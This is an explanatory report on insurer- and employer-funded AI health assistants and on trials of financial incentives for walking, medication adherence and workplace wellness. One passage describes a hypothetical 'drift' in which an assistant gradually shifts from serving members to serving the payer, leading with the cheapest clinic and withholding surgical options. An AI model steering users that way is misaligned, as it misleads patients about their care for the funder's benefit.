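# AI assistants paid for by employers and insurers, and the enforcement of behavior through data

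## Who pays, who is measured and who gets the advice

For years, American employers and health insurers have paid for step counters, questionnaires and cash rewards meant to change how people look after their health. Since 2025, several of the largest insurers have added AI assistants, which are chat programs built on large language models. These assistants answer questions about doctors, prices and coverage, and some also answer questions about symptoms. Users rarely pay for them directly. The organizations that do pay also cover much of the cost when a user falls ill, picks an expensive clinic or misses work, so they have a financial interest in what the assistant recommends.

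Oscar Health, which sells insurance mainly to individuals and families, runs an assistant called Oswell. Oscar Health's *Conozca a Oswell* includes a sample question from a member whose hip hurts. The member wonders whether it is only arthritis, and asks which doctor has an early appointment and what the visit would cost. Oswell answers such questions using the member's medical records, past exchanges with Oscar's care guides and the plan's benefit documents. It gathers some details, offers basic guidance and passes harder or more sensitive questions to a human care team. Oscar warns that no clinician reviews the answers, that they may be wrong or incomplete, and that members should not rely on them for decisions about their health, which include choosing a doctor for a sore hip.

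Oscar is the *payer* here, the party that funds the assistant. In other arrangements, the payer is an employer or a public program. Oscar is also the *deployer*, the company that configures the assistant and offers it to people. OpenAI is the model maker; Oscar Health (2025) announced Oswell as a personal agent "powered by OpenAI". The member is the *user*. These roles are often split among more companies. Many large American employers pay their staff's medical claims from their own funds and hire an insurer to run the plan, so an employee who chats with the insurer's assistant may be using a tool that the insurer deploys and the employer pays for.

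A *principal* is a party on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, is supposed to act. An assistant like Oswell has at least two, the company that gives it instructions and the member who asks it questions. The company's instructions normally go in the *system prompt*, which the member does not see. A language model writes its answer as a continuation of a text, and the system prompt is the opening part, supplied by the deployer. It holds standing instructions on tone, topics to avoid and what to put forward. One instruction might be to list doctors in the plan's network before any others. The member's question comes next, along with any records the software has fetched. A member who gets a list of three doctors cannot easily tell whether their order reflects skill, distance or the price to the plan.

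### What each party wants

The member wants the pain to stop soon, at a price known in advance. The insurer wants to pay out less in claims than it collects in premiums, and to keep the member, who can switch to a competitor next year. The model maker earns money from the contract and has little direct stake in which treatment the member chooses.

Much of the time the insurer and the member want the same thing. If exercises keep a member's arthritis from getting worse, the member avoids an operation and the insurer avoids paying for it. In another example, *How Cigna's AI chief is investing in the technology to cut costs* (Kell, 2026) reports that Cigna used AI to study thousands of past customer conversations about biosimilars, which are close but not exact counterparts of expensive drugs made from living organisms. Cigna then wrote messages encouraging patients to switch. One of the expensive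 drugs, Humira, can cost a patient $7,000 a month. Katya Andresen, Cigna's chief data, digital and AI officer, told Kell that more than 80 percent chose the biosimilar, that this brought "a lot more margin", and that patients saved a couple of hundred million dollars.

Andresen gave no comparison group, so some of those patients might have switched without the messages. Still, both gains are believable, because US regulators approve both kinds of drug and the cheaper one treats the same conditions. But the same method of tuning messages on thousands of conversations could also move people toward a cheaper option that suits them worse.

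Suppose a member needs a hip replacement. The operation could give the member many years of easier walking, but the insurer pays the surgeon now and may lose the member to a rival before it saves any money. An insurer can want a patient to try physical therapy first for good medical reasons, financial reasons or both, and the patient can't tell which from the advice alone.

When an employer pays for the assistant, its interests and the employee's can differ over smaller matters. An employee with a fever who asks whether to go to work may want to stay in bed, while the employer wants the shift covered, though probably not if that means infecting the rest of the office. Private facts are a harder case. An employee who mentions a pregnancy or a return to heavy drinking will get better advice, but a manager who learned of it could hold it against that person at the next promotion.

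Still, there is a good case for having employers and insurers pay. They bear much of the cost of illness, which gives them a reason to fund help that few users would buy for themselves. Axios' *CVS wants to become the AI front door to health care* (2026) pointed out that health companies have spent years trying to get consumers to use apps regularly and have mostly failed. Randall (2026), in *Vitality AI targets rising employer costs with health data*, reported on a survey of 2,000 American workers in which 53 percent said they had delayed or avoided preventive care because of cost. Vitality commissioned the survey and has an interest in the result, since it sells health programs to employers. But a payer can remove the cost of a screening by covering it, which a chatbot can't do by giving good advice.

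An insurer also has the plan documents and claims history, which a general-purpose chatbot lacks unless the user supplies them. People use those chatbots anyway. About 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI, according to a Gallup poll cited by Kell. An assistant that can check what the plan covers and transfer the conversation to a nurse has advantages over a general-purpose chatbot.

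Employers expect health costs to rise by a median of 9.2 percent in 2027 before any changes to their plans, according to a survey by Business Group on Health, an association of large employers, that Randall reported. They can respond by cutting coverage, charging staff more or trying to keep people healthier, and most employees would presumably prefer the last. Cigna, an insurer, is taking a similar approach and projects savings of $200 million over three years from AI and predictive tools that help identify chronic conditions and connect patients with clinicians early. If that forecast proves right, patients will benefit too.

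### The insurers' assistants in late 2026

UnitedHealthcare was the largest private insurer in the United States in autumn 2025, with 50.1 million members (Healthcare Dive, 2025). When it introduced its AI assistant, Avery, in March 2026, about 6.5 million people in employer plans had access, as did 160,000 in Medicare Advantage, the federally funded private plans for older and disabled Americans (UnitedHealthcare, 2026). Together they made up roughly 13 percent of the membership. The company planned to reach 20.5 million people by the end of the year.

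Avery, UnitedHealthcare's AI companion for members, answers questions about coverage, claims and costs, tells members about rewards and wellness programs, and can phone a primary care practice to book an appointment. If a member needs a person, it transfers the call to a company advocate with a summary of the conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare launches Avery, a generative AI companion for members*, the company developed Avery using patterns from advocates' conversations and voice calls, and judges its quality partly by resolution and time. About 90 percent of users have not asked for further help, a figure that includes both people who got their answer and people who gave up.

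UnitedHealthcare describes Avery as guiding members to "quality, affordable network providers". Who saves from a cheaper provider depends on how much the member has already spent on care that year. Members who have not yet met the deductible, the sum they pay before the plan starts to contribute, save money themselves. Members who have reached the plan's annual limit on out-of-pocket spending pay nothing more for in-network care, so the whole saving goes to the payer.

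Elevance Health, the parent of the Anthem plans, has reported the widest access to an AI assistant. About 22 million members of its commercial plans had access in December 2025, and it planned to add Medicare members in 2026 (Elevance Health, 2025). A member can ask whether the plan pays for an operation and receive a list of in-network providers, a breakdown of coverage and a personal cost estimate. However, only a little over 20 percent of eligible members had used the company's tool for matching people with providers by the time of an April earnings call, Becker's reported in *Inside Elevance’s $1B AI investment*.

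Cigna reported higher early use of its assistant, which it introduced in phases. Two-thirds of customers with access had tried it and four in five found it helpful, according to preliminary results in Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna rolling out new tech tools to simplify the member experience*. These shares mean little without the number of customers behind them. Cigna also differs in having built an insurance product around the tools. Cigna Healthcare (2025) launched Clearity, an employer plan with no deductible, in which members pay fixed fees that vary across up to four tiers of in-network care. The AI tools show the fee before the member chooses. Such a plan hardly requires the assistant to persuade anyone, because the employer has already chosen the price differences and the assistant only has to show them.

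Aetna placed its assistant throughout its website and app instead of in a separate chat window. Testing began in October 2025, and Aetna (2025) planned to widen access through the first half of 2026. In one of its sample questions, a parent asks what a son's bad tooth-brushing habits are costing. Aetna also planned for the assistant to offer help unasked. For example, if a member was reading about coverage for physical therapy, it would offer to help find an in-network therapist.

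Aetna's parent company, CVS Health, has a larger project called Health100, which it developed with Google. In July 2026 CVS planned to try it with a small group of customers before expanding access later in the year. David Joyner, the chief executive, told Axios that a patient with diabetes, for example, could learn that their blood sugar is trending upward, get a reminder to refill their insulin before a trip, book an overdue eye exam and hear that a lower-cost medicine is available. This would help the patient, and it would also help CVS in several ways, because CVS owns pharmacies and clinics as well as an insurer. A pharmacy earns money on a refill that an insurer pays for, so the payer's interests can differ from one part of the company to another.

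Oscar, which is much smaller than these companies, has worked to give its assistant, Oswell, more information about new members. Insurers usually learn about new members from claims, weeks or months after treatment. Pennic (2026), in *Oscar Health and HealthEx Leverage TEFCA Individual Access to Bring Medical Records*, reported that people joining Oscar can now opt in during account setup to import records from hospitals, clinics and laboratories across the country. Oswell can then give better answers from the first day of coverage, but only if members let a fuller medical history into the insurer's app.

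### Rewards and the data behind them

Other programs pay people to do something and use a sensor to check that they did it. Vitality has combined this older idea with a language model. Its platform, Vitality AI, uses Google's Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Vitality and Google Partner to Bring AI-Powered Health Solutions to Millions* (2025). In September 2026, Vitality began offering the platform to American employers, promising lower medical costs. The system analyzes a member's conditions, activity and other data, chooses an action for them and can change it soon after new data arrive. Health & Protection reported that Vitality was adding sleep data from Oura rings. According to Randall, more than 210,000 people have received a personalized action since June 2025, and 54 percent of them completed at least one. Vitality attaches incentives to its recommendations, so the same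 company advises members, measures them and rewards them.

Google also reaches employees through Weight Watchers. *Google Fitbit and Weight Watchers Team Up on Employer-Sponsored Weight Health* (Pennic, 2026) describes a program in which staff at selected companies can earn a Fitbit Air tracker and a subscription to Google's premium health software by meeting milestones for activity in the program and time spent in it. The tracker sends steps, heart rate and sleep data to the employee's Weight Watchers profile, where care teams can consult them alongside any treatment with weight-loss drugs. The employer funds the program, Weight Watchers runs it and Google supplies the device and software.

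The milestone determines what kind of reward the tracker is. If employees earn it by logging meals or staying enrolled for three months, it is a *participation reward*, which they get for taking part whatever the result. If they earn it by walking 7,000 steps a day, it is a *health-contingent reward*, which depends on reaching an activity or health target. A *surcharge* is an extra premium or fee for people who do not take part or do not reach a target, such as $50 a month for an employee who skips a health screening.

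*Enforcement* is the broader practice of using measured behavior to grant or withhold money, coverage or standing at work. For example, an insurer enforces behavior when it cancels a premium discount after a tracker shows four idle weeks. An insurer can also measure behavior without enforcing it. Yesil (2026), in *Smart Rings Move Into Medicare Workflows*, described a Medicare Advantage insurer that uses Oura rings to look for signs of sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night. When a ring registers more breathing disturbances than usual, an automated message asks the member to fill in a questionnaire, and the results go to the member's primary care doctor. Yesil mentions no reward or penalty tied to whether the member responds. The insurer and the member both benefit if the doctor finds apnea early, but a ring can only flag a risk, and false alarms would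 send people to sleep studies they do not need.

*Drift* is a gradual shift in the assistant's behavior from serving the user's goals toward serving the payer's, and it can happen without anyone at the company deciding that it should. For example, an assistant might at launch list every suitable hip surgeon nearby. Two years and many small cost-saving adjustments later, it might open with the cheapest clinic and mention surgery only when asked.

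### How to tell whether a program works

Vitality says that people in its personalized steps program went from about 4,900 steps a day before enrolling to 6,900 after completing it. Randall reported that the figure covers roughly 1,500 members who took part for at least five weeks, so it leaves out everyone who quit sooner. It also doesn't show how much of the increase came from the program. Members may have walked more anyway, because they signed up in spring or had just decided to get fit.

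A *randomized trial* deals with this by choosing at random which employees in a group get the offer. Researchers later compare those who got it with those who didn't. Because the split was random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, health and motivation, so a difference too large to be luck is due to the offer.

The comparison has to include everyone, even people who turn down the offer. An *intention-to-treat estimate* is the difference in average outcomes between all the people who got the offer and all those who did not. Suppose an employer offers a program to 500 employees chosen at random from 1,000. Two hundred join and each walks 1,000 more steps a day than they otherwise would have, while the other 300 change nothing. The average gain across the 500 is 200 times 1,000 divided by 500, or 400 steps a day. An employer deciding whether to offer the program to the whole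 workforce needs this average, not the 1,000-step gain among participants that an advertisement would quote.

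## How sensor-based reward schemes work and what trials of them found

In a sensor-based reward scheme, a tracker counts a person's steps, software compares the count with a target, and the payer credits money or points if the person has reached it. The person sees the result and decides whether to walk more the next day. Schemes usually repeat this process daily or weekly.

### The reward rule and what it costs

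The simplest rule pays a fixed sum for each day that a person's steps reach a threshold, and nothing for other days. If the sum is $1.40 and the threshold is 7,000 steps, a day with 15,000 steps earns the same as a day with 7,000, and a day with 6,900 earns nothing. *Modeling lottery incentives for daily adherence*, a statistical paper about such schemes, records each day as a 1 if the participant met the goal and a 0 if not.

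How people respond depends on how much they already walk. Someone who walks 9,000 steps a day can collect the $1.40 without changing anything. Someone who walks 6,000 needs about ten more minutes of walking and may think the money is worth it. Someone who walks 2,000 needs another 5,000 steps, which takes most of an hour, for the same money. That person's health would probably benefit most from more walking, but they have the weakest financial reason to try.

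Suppose an employer offers 100 staff $1.40 for each day they walk 7,000 steps. Forty of them already do so on a normal day, and the money persuades 10 more. The employer pays 50 people a total of $70 a day, so each additional person who reaches the goal costs it $7.00 a day, five times the advertised rate. In general, this cost is *r* × (*A* + *E*) / *E*, where *r* is the advertised rate, *A* is the number of people who would have reached the goal anyway and *E* is the number who reach it because of the payment. If the money had persuaded only five people, the cost would have been $12.60 each.

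The other $56 goes to people who were walking anyway. They benefit from the money, but a payer that wants more walking for what it spends has a reason to set individual targets, say 1,000 steps above each person's usual count. Staff would then have a reason to walk less while the employer was measuring their usual count, and someone who has always walked 10,000 steps would have to reach 11,000 to earn what a colleague who usually walks 3,000 gets for 4,000.

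### Gains, lotteries and losses

A payer can offer the same money in different ways. In a gain design, people earn $1.40 after each successful day. In a lottery, each successful day brings a chance of a prize, and the average payout per successful day is about $1.40. In a loss design, people start the month with $42 and lose $1.40 for each day they miss. Someone who reaches the goal on 20 days out of 30 receives $28 under either the gain or the loss design. However, people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion.

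Mitesh Patel, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, led a trial of all three designs, *Framing Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity Among Overweight and Obese Adults* (2016). It covered 281 employees with a body mass index of at least 27. Everyone had a goal of 7,000 steps a day and got daily feedback, including a control group that could not earn anything by walking. The trial therefore measured only the effect of the money, not the effect of having a goal and a tracker.

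Over 13 weeks, the control group met the goal on 30 percent of days, the gain group on 35 percent, the lottery group on 36 percent and the loss group on 45 percent. Only the loss group did significantly better than the control group. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, noted that incentives of equal amounts had different effects depending on how the researchers framed them. By the formula above, each extra goal-day cost about $9.80 in the gain group and $4.20 in the loss group, but the gain group's figure is uncertain because its five-point lead over the control group could be due to chance.

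The effect on total walking was less clear. The loss group took 861 more steps a day than the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The rule could help explain this, because it pays people to get from 6,000 steps to 7,000 but not to go further.

A payer will probably like the loss design, since users meet their goals on more days for the same money. Users may be less sure, because the dislike of losing that gets someone out for a walk in the rain also makes missed days more unpleasant. Some would rather earn a little less often than watch a balance shrink.

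Lotteries also appeal because people give small chances too much weight, according to *Changing health behaviors using financial incentives*, a review of the behavioral economics. The review describes a second Pennsylvania trial, *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Lottery-Based Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* (2018), which compared three lotteries among 209 employees. One offered a 1 in 4 chance of $5 and another a 1 in 400 chance of $500, each worth an average of $1.25 a day. The third combined an 18 percent chance of $5 with a 1 percent chance of $50, worth an average of $1.40 a day. Only the third lottery beat the control group.

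There is little sign that lotteries do better than fixed payments. *Fixed Versus Lottery Incentives for Promoting Engagement With a Cadence-Based Smartphone App* (Hayashi, Imai and colleagues, 2026) had 20 people in Japan try both. For each brisk 15-minute walk, they earned either ¥70 or a one in five chance of ¥350. They completed 3.4 walks a week with fixed payments and 3.7 with the lottery. The trial was too small to detect a moderate difference, and the researchers kept fixed payments because they were simpler to run. *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults* (Bachireddy, Joung and colleagues, 2019) compared payment schedules and found that spreading a fixed total evenly over time produced more activity than payments that started high and fell or started low and rose.

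### The Singapore trial

The most informative workplace trial is probably TRIPPA, which compared money with a tracker alone and kept following people after the money stopped. *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 800 full-time workers, most of them in desk jobs, from 13 organizations in Singapore to four groups. The control group got no tracker, the second group got a Fitbit, the third got a Fitbit and earned money for a charity of their choice, and the fourth got a Fitbit and earned cash for themselves.

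Participants in the charity and cash groups earned S$15 for a week with 50,000 to 70,000 steps and S$30 (then about US$22) for a week with 70,000 or more. The other two groups received S$4 a week whatever they did, to keep them in the study. Payments lasted six months, and the researchers measured everyone again six months later.

The researchers judged success by minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity, such as brisk walking, in bouts of at least ten minutes. People in all four groups wore a sealed accelerometer for a week at the start, at six months and at twelve months. This device was separate from the one used to determine their pay.

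At six months, the cash group was doing 29 more minutes of physical activity a week than the control group, and the charity group 21 more. The tracker-only group was doing 16 minutes more than the control group and 13 minutes less than the cash group, but both differences could have been due to chance. The cash group did take about 700 more steps a day than the tracker-only group.

The control group's activity fell by 16 minutes a week while the cash group's rose by 13, so more than half of the 29-minute difference came from the control group's decline. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that people had been unusually active at the start because they had just joined a study. When planning the trial, the researchers had taken 30 minutes a week as the smallest increase likely to matter for health, and the difference between the groups fell just short of that.

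Weight, blood pressure, estimated fitness and quality of life did not improve significantly in any group at six or twelve months. Participants averaged about 35 years old and only 9 percent had high blood pressure, so many had little room to improve. Steps were also a weak *proxy metric*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. People can reach 10,000 steps through light activity spread over the day, and the cash group walked more than the control group but did only about four more minutes of brisk activity a day. Finkelstein and colleagues suggested paying for brisk minutes directly.

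The cash group earned an average of S$620 each, or about S$24 a week for those 29 minutes. The paper reports that 62 percent of this money went to people who were active at the start, but that does not fit its other figures. They made up 37 percent of the cash group, and if they had all earned the maximum of S$30 a week for 26 weeks, they would have received about 47 percent of the total. If they earned at least their proportional share, the true figure is between 37 and 47 percent. That is still a lot of money for the people who needed the least encouragement.

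Six months after the payments ended, the tracker-only group was exercising 37 minutes a week more than the control group, and the charity group 32 minutes more. The cash group's lead over the control group had shrunk to 15 minutes, which could be due to chance. The cash group was also exercising 23 minutes a week less than the tracker-only group, which had never been paid. One explanation is that payment weakens people's own reasons for exercising, so they do less once it stops.

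That would be an important result for employers, but the evidence for it is weak. The shortfall came mainly from people who were already active, a subgroup not explicitly specified in the study protocol. There was also no shortfall in steps, which were nearly equal in the cash and tracker-only groups.

### Wear time and cheating

A tracker counts steps only while someone wears it, so paying people for steps can raise the recorded count either because they walk more or because they wear the tracker for longer. In the TRIPPA trial, 88 percent of the cash group were still wearing their Fitbits at six months, compared with 62 percent of the charity and tracker-only groups combined.

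The measured effect of the payments differed between the trial's two devices. Among people still wearing a Fitbit, the cash group averaged 11,010 steps a day during the paid months and the tracker-only group 8,550, a difference of 2,460. The sealed accelerometers showed a difference of 700 at six months. These figures aren't exactly comparable, because the Fitbit figures average all the paid weeks and exclude everyone who had stopped wearing the device. But an employer normally has only the tracker's data, which in this case would have made the payments look more than three times as effective.

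Wear time also affected the sealed device's results. The cash group wore it longer than the others, probably because they put both devices on together. When the researchers adjusted for wear time, the cash group's lead shrank.

People can also cheat by lending the tracker to a colleague who runs or clipping it to a dog. Before each payment, Finkelstein and colleagues asked participants to sign an oath that the steps were their own. They also counted no more than 20,000 steps a day. This cap was meant to prevent injuries, but it would also limit the most blatant cheating. The researchers gave no estimate of how many people cheated.

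In their Shanghai study, *Effects of group communication norms on daily steps*, Jia, Xiao and colleagues (2025) capped daily counts at 30,000 steps and discarded days with fewer than 1,000. The minimum removes days when someone left their phone on a desk, but also days when someone was ill in bed. A payer using such a minimum to decide on rewards would have to choose between wrongly discarding days of real inactivity and wrongly counting days when the phone wasn't carried.

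### Steps while the payments last

In most trials, people walked somewhat more while they were being paid. *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees* (Vitzthum, Krüger and Weyh, 2024) reviewed six workplace studies with 2,646 participants, including TRIPPA and the gain group from Pennsylvania. Four of the six found more activity during the paid period. The schemes were too different for their results to be pooled. A Canadian university offered staff at most about $18 over a month, while TRIPPA offered up to $577 over six months. Other schemes paid $10 for each visit to the company gym. Three of the six studies had a high risk of bias.

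For financial incentives more generally, a meta-analysis of 12 randomized trials, cited in *Does a walking intervention work equally in low and high walkable areas?*, found an increase of 607 steps a day, or about six minutes of walking, during the paid period.

These schemes can keep people more active for as long as they run, at least among people with a strong reason to take part. *Effect of Gamification, Financial Incentives, or Both to Increase Physical Activity* (2024) describes the BE ACTIVE trial, which enrolled 1,062 people who had heart disease or a high risk of it, half of them over 67. For 12 months, some played a game with points, some stood to lose small sums of money, and some did both. According to the American College of Cardiology's *BE ACTIVE* (2024), these strategies raised daily walking by about 10 percent, and the increase lasted for a year.

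Studies without random assignment tend to report larger effects. Jia and colleagues followed 2,985 employees at 32 Shanghai worksites for 13 weeks. Employees who competed in teams for cash prizes added 2,523 steps a day, against 470 for those who only tracked their steps. But each worksite chose whether to join the competition. Those with more motivated staff were presumably more likely to join, which may explain some of the difference.

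Before-and-after comparisons can mislead even more. *Tracked Physical Activity Levels Before and After a Change in Incentive Strategy* (McCarthy, Potts and Fisher, 2024) studied 1,666 users of BetterPoints, a British rewards app. To control costs, the company replaced points worth at most 3p a day with tickets for a monthly prize draw. Average activity rose from 138 minutes in the last week of the old scheme to 156 in the first week of the new one, a statistically significant increase. But activity had already been rising before the change, and within two months the median user was recording none, which a comparison of those two weeks alone would have missed.

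The gains Vitality reports for its steps program come from the same kind of comparison, without random assignment. McCarthy and colleagues also mention a 2019 study of Vitality's rewards in Britain, which found that large long-term incentives worked better when combined with small immediate ones. That study didn't use random assignment either.

### Health

HeartStrong was a promising test of sensors and rewards because insurers and heart patients both want to prevent a second heart attack, and cheap daily pills make one less likely. The trial enrolled 1,509 insured patients who had recently had a heart attack. The incentive group received wireless bottles for drugs such as statins and aspirin, and the bottles recorded each opening. Patients in this group could win $5 or $50 in a lottery if they took their medication. They also had a friend or relative as a supporter, and access to a social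 worker. The control group received usual care.

After a year, the program had not significantly increased use of the drugs or reduced further heart attacks and similar events, according to the summary in *A pilot randomized clinical trial of gamification to increase medication adherence*. The paper also describes trials in which daily lotteries or text reminders raised recorded statin use by 13 to 19 percentage points without lowering cholesterol. Statins lower cholesterol, so the records may have overstated how many extra pills people swallowed. A bottle can register only that someone opened it. People in the control groups may also have taken pills that the bottles missed, for instance after moving a week's supply into a pill organizer.

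Walking is harder to fake for months, but its health effects have been just as hard to find. Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of behavioural economics‐based financial incentives and social feedback on glycaemic control*, randomized 99 adults in Hong Kong diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within the past year. Participants in two groups started with HK$1,000, about US$128, and lost HK$40 each week they missed a personal step target. Those in one of these groups also learned how many other participants had met their targets, and had their own results sent to a person they chose.

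At six months the two groups were walking 1,283 and 1,545 more steps a day than the control group, but their blood sugar was no better. The researchers got far fewer than the 261 participants they wanted, partly because of the pandemic, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. The results are evidence against a large one, since the researchers had planned to detect a drop of 0.6 percentage points in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, and the confidence intervals extend only to a drop of about 0.3 points. The participants were already averaging around 10,000 steps a day when they joined, and less active patients might have gained more.

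Paying for weight loss has done a little better. *Enhancing Weight Loss Programs*, a meta-analysis, found a small effect while payments lasted and greater success when programs paid for a bodily result such as weight. Such a result is closer to the outcome the payer cares about, but people control it less directly than they control whether they take a walk.

### After the payments stop

In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) observed at the start of their workplace experiment that financial incentives often have strong short-run effects that disappear when a program ends. Later trials mostly fit that description. In the Pennsylvania framing trial, the loss group's advantage was gone during the 13 unpaid weeks that followed. In Hong Kong, the gains shrank to 236 and 308 steps a day within three months. In *Effect of Gamification With and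 Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity*, a trial among overweight American veterans, a game combined with money that people could lose added about 1,200 steps a day, and 564 after it ended. None of these remaining gains was statistically significant.

A meta-analysis of 12 trials found that people walked 607 more steps a day while they were being paid and 514 more after the payments stopped. *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives* cites another review, in which only 4 of 18 studies showed a benefit after the program. The two reviews may conflict less than they seem to. Small trials can easily miss an effect of a few hundred steps, so counting the studies that reached significance makes a modest lasting effect seem rarer than it is.

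TRIPPA offers a possible explanation. Six months after the last payment, the cash group was taking 500 more steps a day than workers who had never had a tracker, close to the pooled figure, but only 60 more than workers who had received a Fitbit and no money for walking. An employer might reasonably conclude that handing out trackers had some lasting benefit and that the cash added none.

The effects of short-term bonuses seem to fade fastest. *Boosting Physical Activity* examined a one-week event in which an app doubled the points it awarded. Among the least engaged users, 14 percent became more active, but half of those had slipped back within three weeks.

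### Penalties people choose for themselves

In all of these schemes, the payer or the researchers decided what people stood to gain or lose. *Healthier by Precommitment*, by Janet Schwartz, Daniel Mochon and colleagues, tested letting people decide for themselves. The researchers worked with Discovery, the South African insurer behind Vitality, whose members could already get 25 percent off healthy groceries. The trial covered more than 6,500 households, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Laying Money on the Line Leads to Healthier Food Choices Over Time*. Some households could pledge to raise the healthy share of their shopping by five percentage points for six months, for example from 25 percent to 30 percent, and to give up the discount in any month when they fell short.

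The offer contained no new money, so households that accepted could lose money but not gain any. Still, 36 percent accepted, and their healthy share rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points. There was no similar rise among households that declined or in a control group given only a hypothetical version of the offer. If the households that declined did not change at all, the average effect across all households that received the offer was about 1.3 percentage points (0.36 × 3.5).

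The average of 3.5 points was below the pledged five, so some households must have lost their discount in at least some months. They had to repay it to the company (Freeman News, *Research Notes*, 2015). Dan Ariely, one of the researchers, said that people who failed still wanted to stay in the program. Discovery got healthier members when the pledge worked and kept the discount when it didn't, an arrangement that gives an insurer some reason to welcome customers who overestimate their willpower.

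In a deposit contract, people put up their own money and forfeit it if they miss the goal. Meeker, Knight and colleagues (2021) described such contracts as much more motivating than cash rewards once people have signed them. But it can be hard to get people to sign. Almost two-thirds of the South African households refused to risk even a discount.

Their refusal is a good reason to treat chosen and imposed penalties differently. People who accept a penalty usually already want to reach the goal and think the threat will help them. They also know their own circumstances better than an employer or insurer does. A nurse on night shifts or a man with a bad knee can turn down a pledge to walk 7,000 steps a day, but can't turn down a surcharge. The trial gives no reason to expect that the unwilling 64 percent would have bought more vegetables if Discovery had imposed its rule on everyone. Many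 might just have paid more for their groceries.

The Pennsylvania loss group falls in between. Its members had volunteered for a study, although they did not choose the loss design. The researchers provided the $42, so nobody ended the month poorer than they began it, whereas an employee who pays a surcharge loses their own money.

It can also be hard to tell how freely people chose to take part. Everyone in the Shanghai competition gave written consent, but the researchers wanted at least 80 percent of the staff at each workplace to join, and half of the teams won a cash prize each week. One team's group chat included a message that five members had still not reached 10,000 steps. An employee who didn't want to take part would have had to explain that to the colleagues whose prize was at stake.

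## What randomized trials of workplace wellness programs found

Rewards for walking are often part of a workplace wellness program, a package of measures meant to improve the health of an employer's whole staff. Two large American trials tested such programs, and neither found that they improved measured health or saved money. Some trials that paid people for one specific change, especially quitting smoking, had better results.

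### The package and the promised return

A typical program starts with a *biometric screening*, in which a clinician measures an employee's weight, blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, and a *health risk assessment*, a questionnaire about habits such as smoking, diet and exercise. The employee then picks an activity, such as a fitness class or a stress management course, and earns money or gift cards for completing each step. In 2016, 53 percent of American firms with at least 200 employees offered the screening, 59 percent offered the questionnaire and 83 percent offered some kind of activity, according to a survey cited by Jones, Molitor and Reif in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019).

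Many employers expected wellness programs to pay for themselves. In 2010 the economists Katherine Baicker and David Cutler and the physician Zirui Song pooled earlier studies and estimated that each dollar spent on the programs reduced medical costs by $3.27 and absenteeism costs by $2.73.

However, most studies of these programs had compared firms or employees that chose to take part with those that did not. Such groups may differ from the start, as Baicker later told Harvard Medical School. Baicker and Song went on to run one of the two large trials.

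### The Illinois trial

Jones and two fellow economists ran the other trial at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The university had not previously offered its staff screenings, health questionnaires or payments for wellness activities. In July 2016 the researchers invited 12,459 employees to fill in a 15-minute survey for a $30 gift card, and 4,834 did so. They chose 3,300 respondents at random and offered them a two-year program called iThrive, with paid time off to take part. The other 1,534 formed the control group.

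The researchers also set the rewards at random. In the first year, they offered each employee $0, $100 or $200 for completing the screening and questionnaire, and either $25 or $75 for each of two activities, so the total for completing everything ranged from $50 to $350. Larger rewards raised participation, but with diminishing returns, which was one reason the researchers offered less in the second year.

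In the first year, 56 percent of those offered the program completed the screening and questionnaire, 27 percent completed an activity in the fall, and 22 percent completed one in the spring. These rates were somewhat higher than employers usually achieve, so unusually low participation can't explain the results.

Jones and colleagues examined 42 outcomes after a year and found no significant effect on 40 of them, including every measure of medical spending, productivity and health behavior. With that many outcomes, about two would look significant by luck alone, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, which two effects passed. Employees offered the program were about four percentage points more likely to say they had ever had a health screening, and about six points more likely to say that management made health and safety a priority. The second effect had faded by the end of the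 next year.

Longer follow-up found similar results. Over 30 months, medical spending was about $6 a month higher for employees offered the program than for the control group, after the researchers capped the most extreme bills. The two groups took almost exactly the same amount of sick leave, about six days a year, and went to the campus gym about as often. None of these differences was statistically significant. Without the cap, the program group's spending was $75 a month lower, but that could also be due to chance, since a few very sick people can change an average a lot.

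Reif, Chan and colleagues reported in *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health* (2020) that after 24 months, average systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) was 122.3 in the program group and 122.4 in the control group. Weight, cholesterol and blood sugar did not differ significantly either. Insurance claims showed no significant change in diagnoses of diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, or in visits to doctors and hospitals.

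In the program group, 92.2 percent of people said they had a primary care doctor, compared with 86.1 percent in the control group. That could help them if they get sick later, although they had not visited primary care doctors significantly more often. On average, they also gave slightly lower estimates than the control group of their chances of having high cholesterol, high blood pressure, high blood sugar or obesity, though their measurements were no better.

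These medical results have limits. Only about 36 percent of each group came to the final screening. The researchers also screened the control group at 12 and 24 months for comparison, which may have hidden some benefit of screening. Reif and colleagues could not rule out a fall of as much as a third in emergency visits, which would matter to patients and insurers.

### What the Illinois results rule out

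A trial can miss a real benefit if it is too small. Its 95 percent confidence interval shows, roughly, which true effects fit the data reasonably well. For first-year medical spending, the interval ran from a saving of $21 a month to an extra cost of $55 a month for each person offered the program. The data are therefore consistent with a saving of $10 a month but not with one of $40.

Jones and colleagues used a wider 99 percent confidence interval to test the claim of a three-to-one return. In the first year, the program cost $271 per participant, or $152 per person offered it, since 56 percent took part. The largest annual medical saving within the interval was $396, or $2.61 per dollar spent, less than the $3.27 employers had been told to expect. For sick leave, with each day valued at $240, the largest saving was $91, or 60 cents per dollar, compared with an expected $2.73. These returns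 would be lower still if the $271 included paid time off and the fixed costs of running the program.

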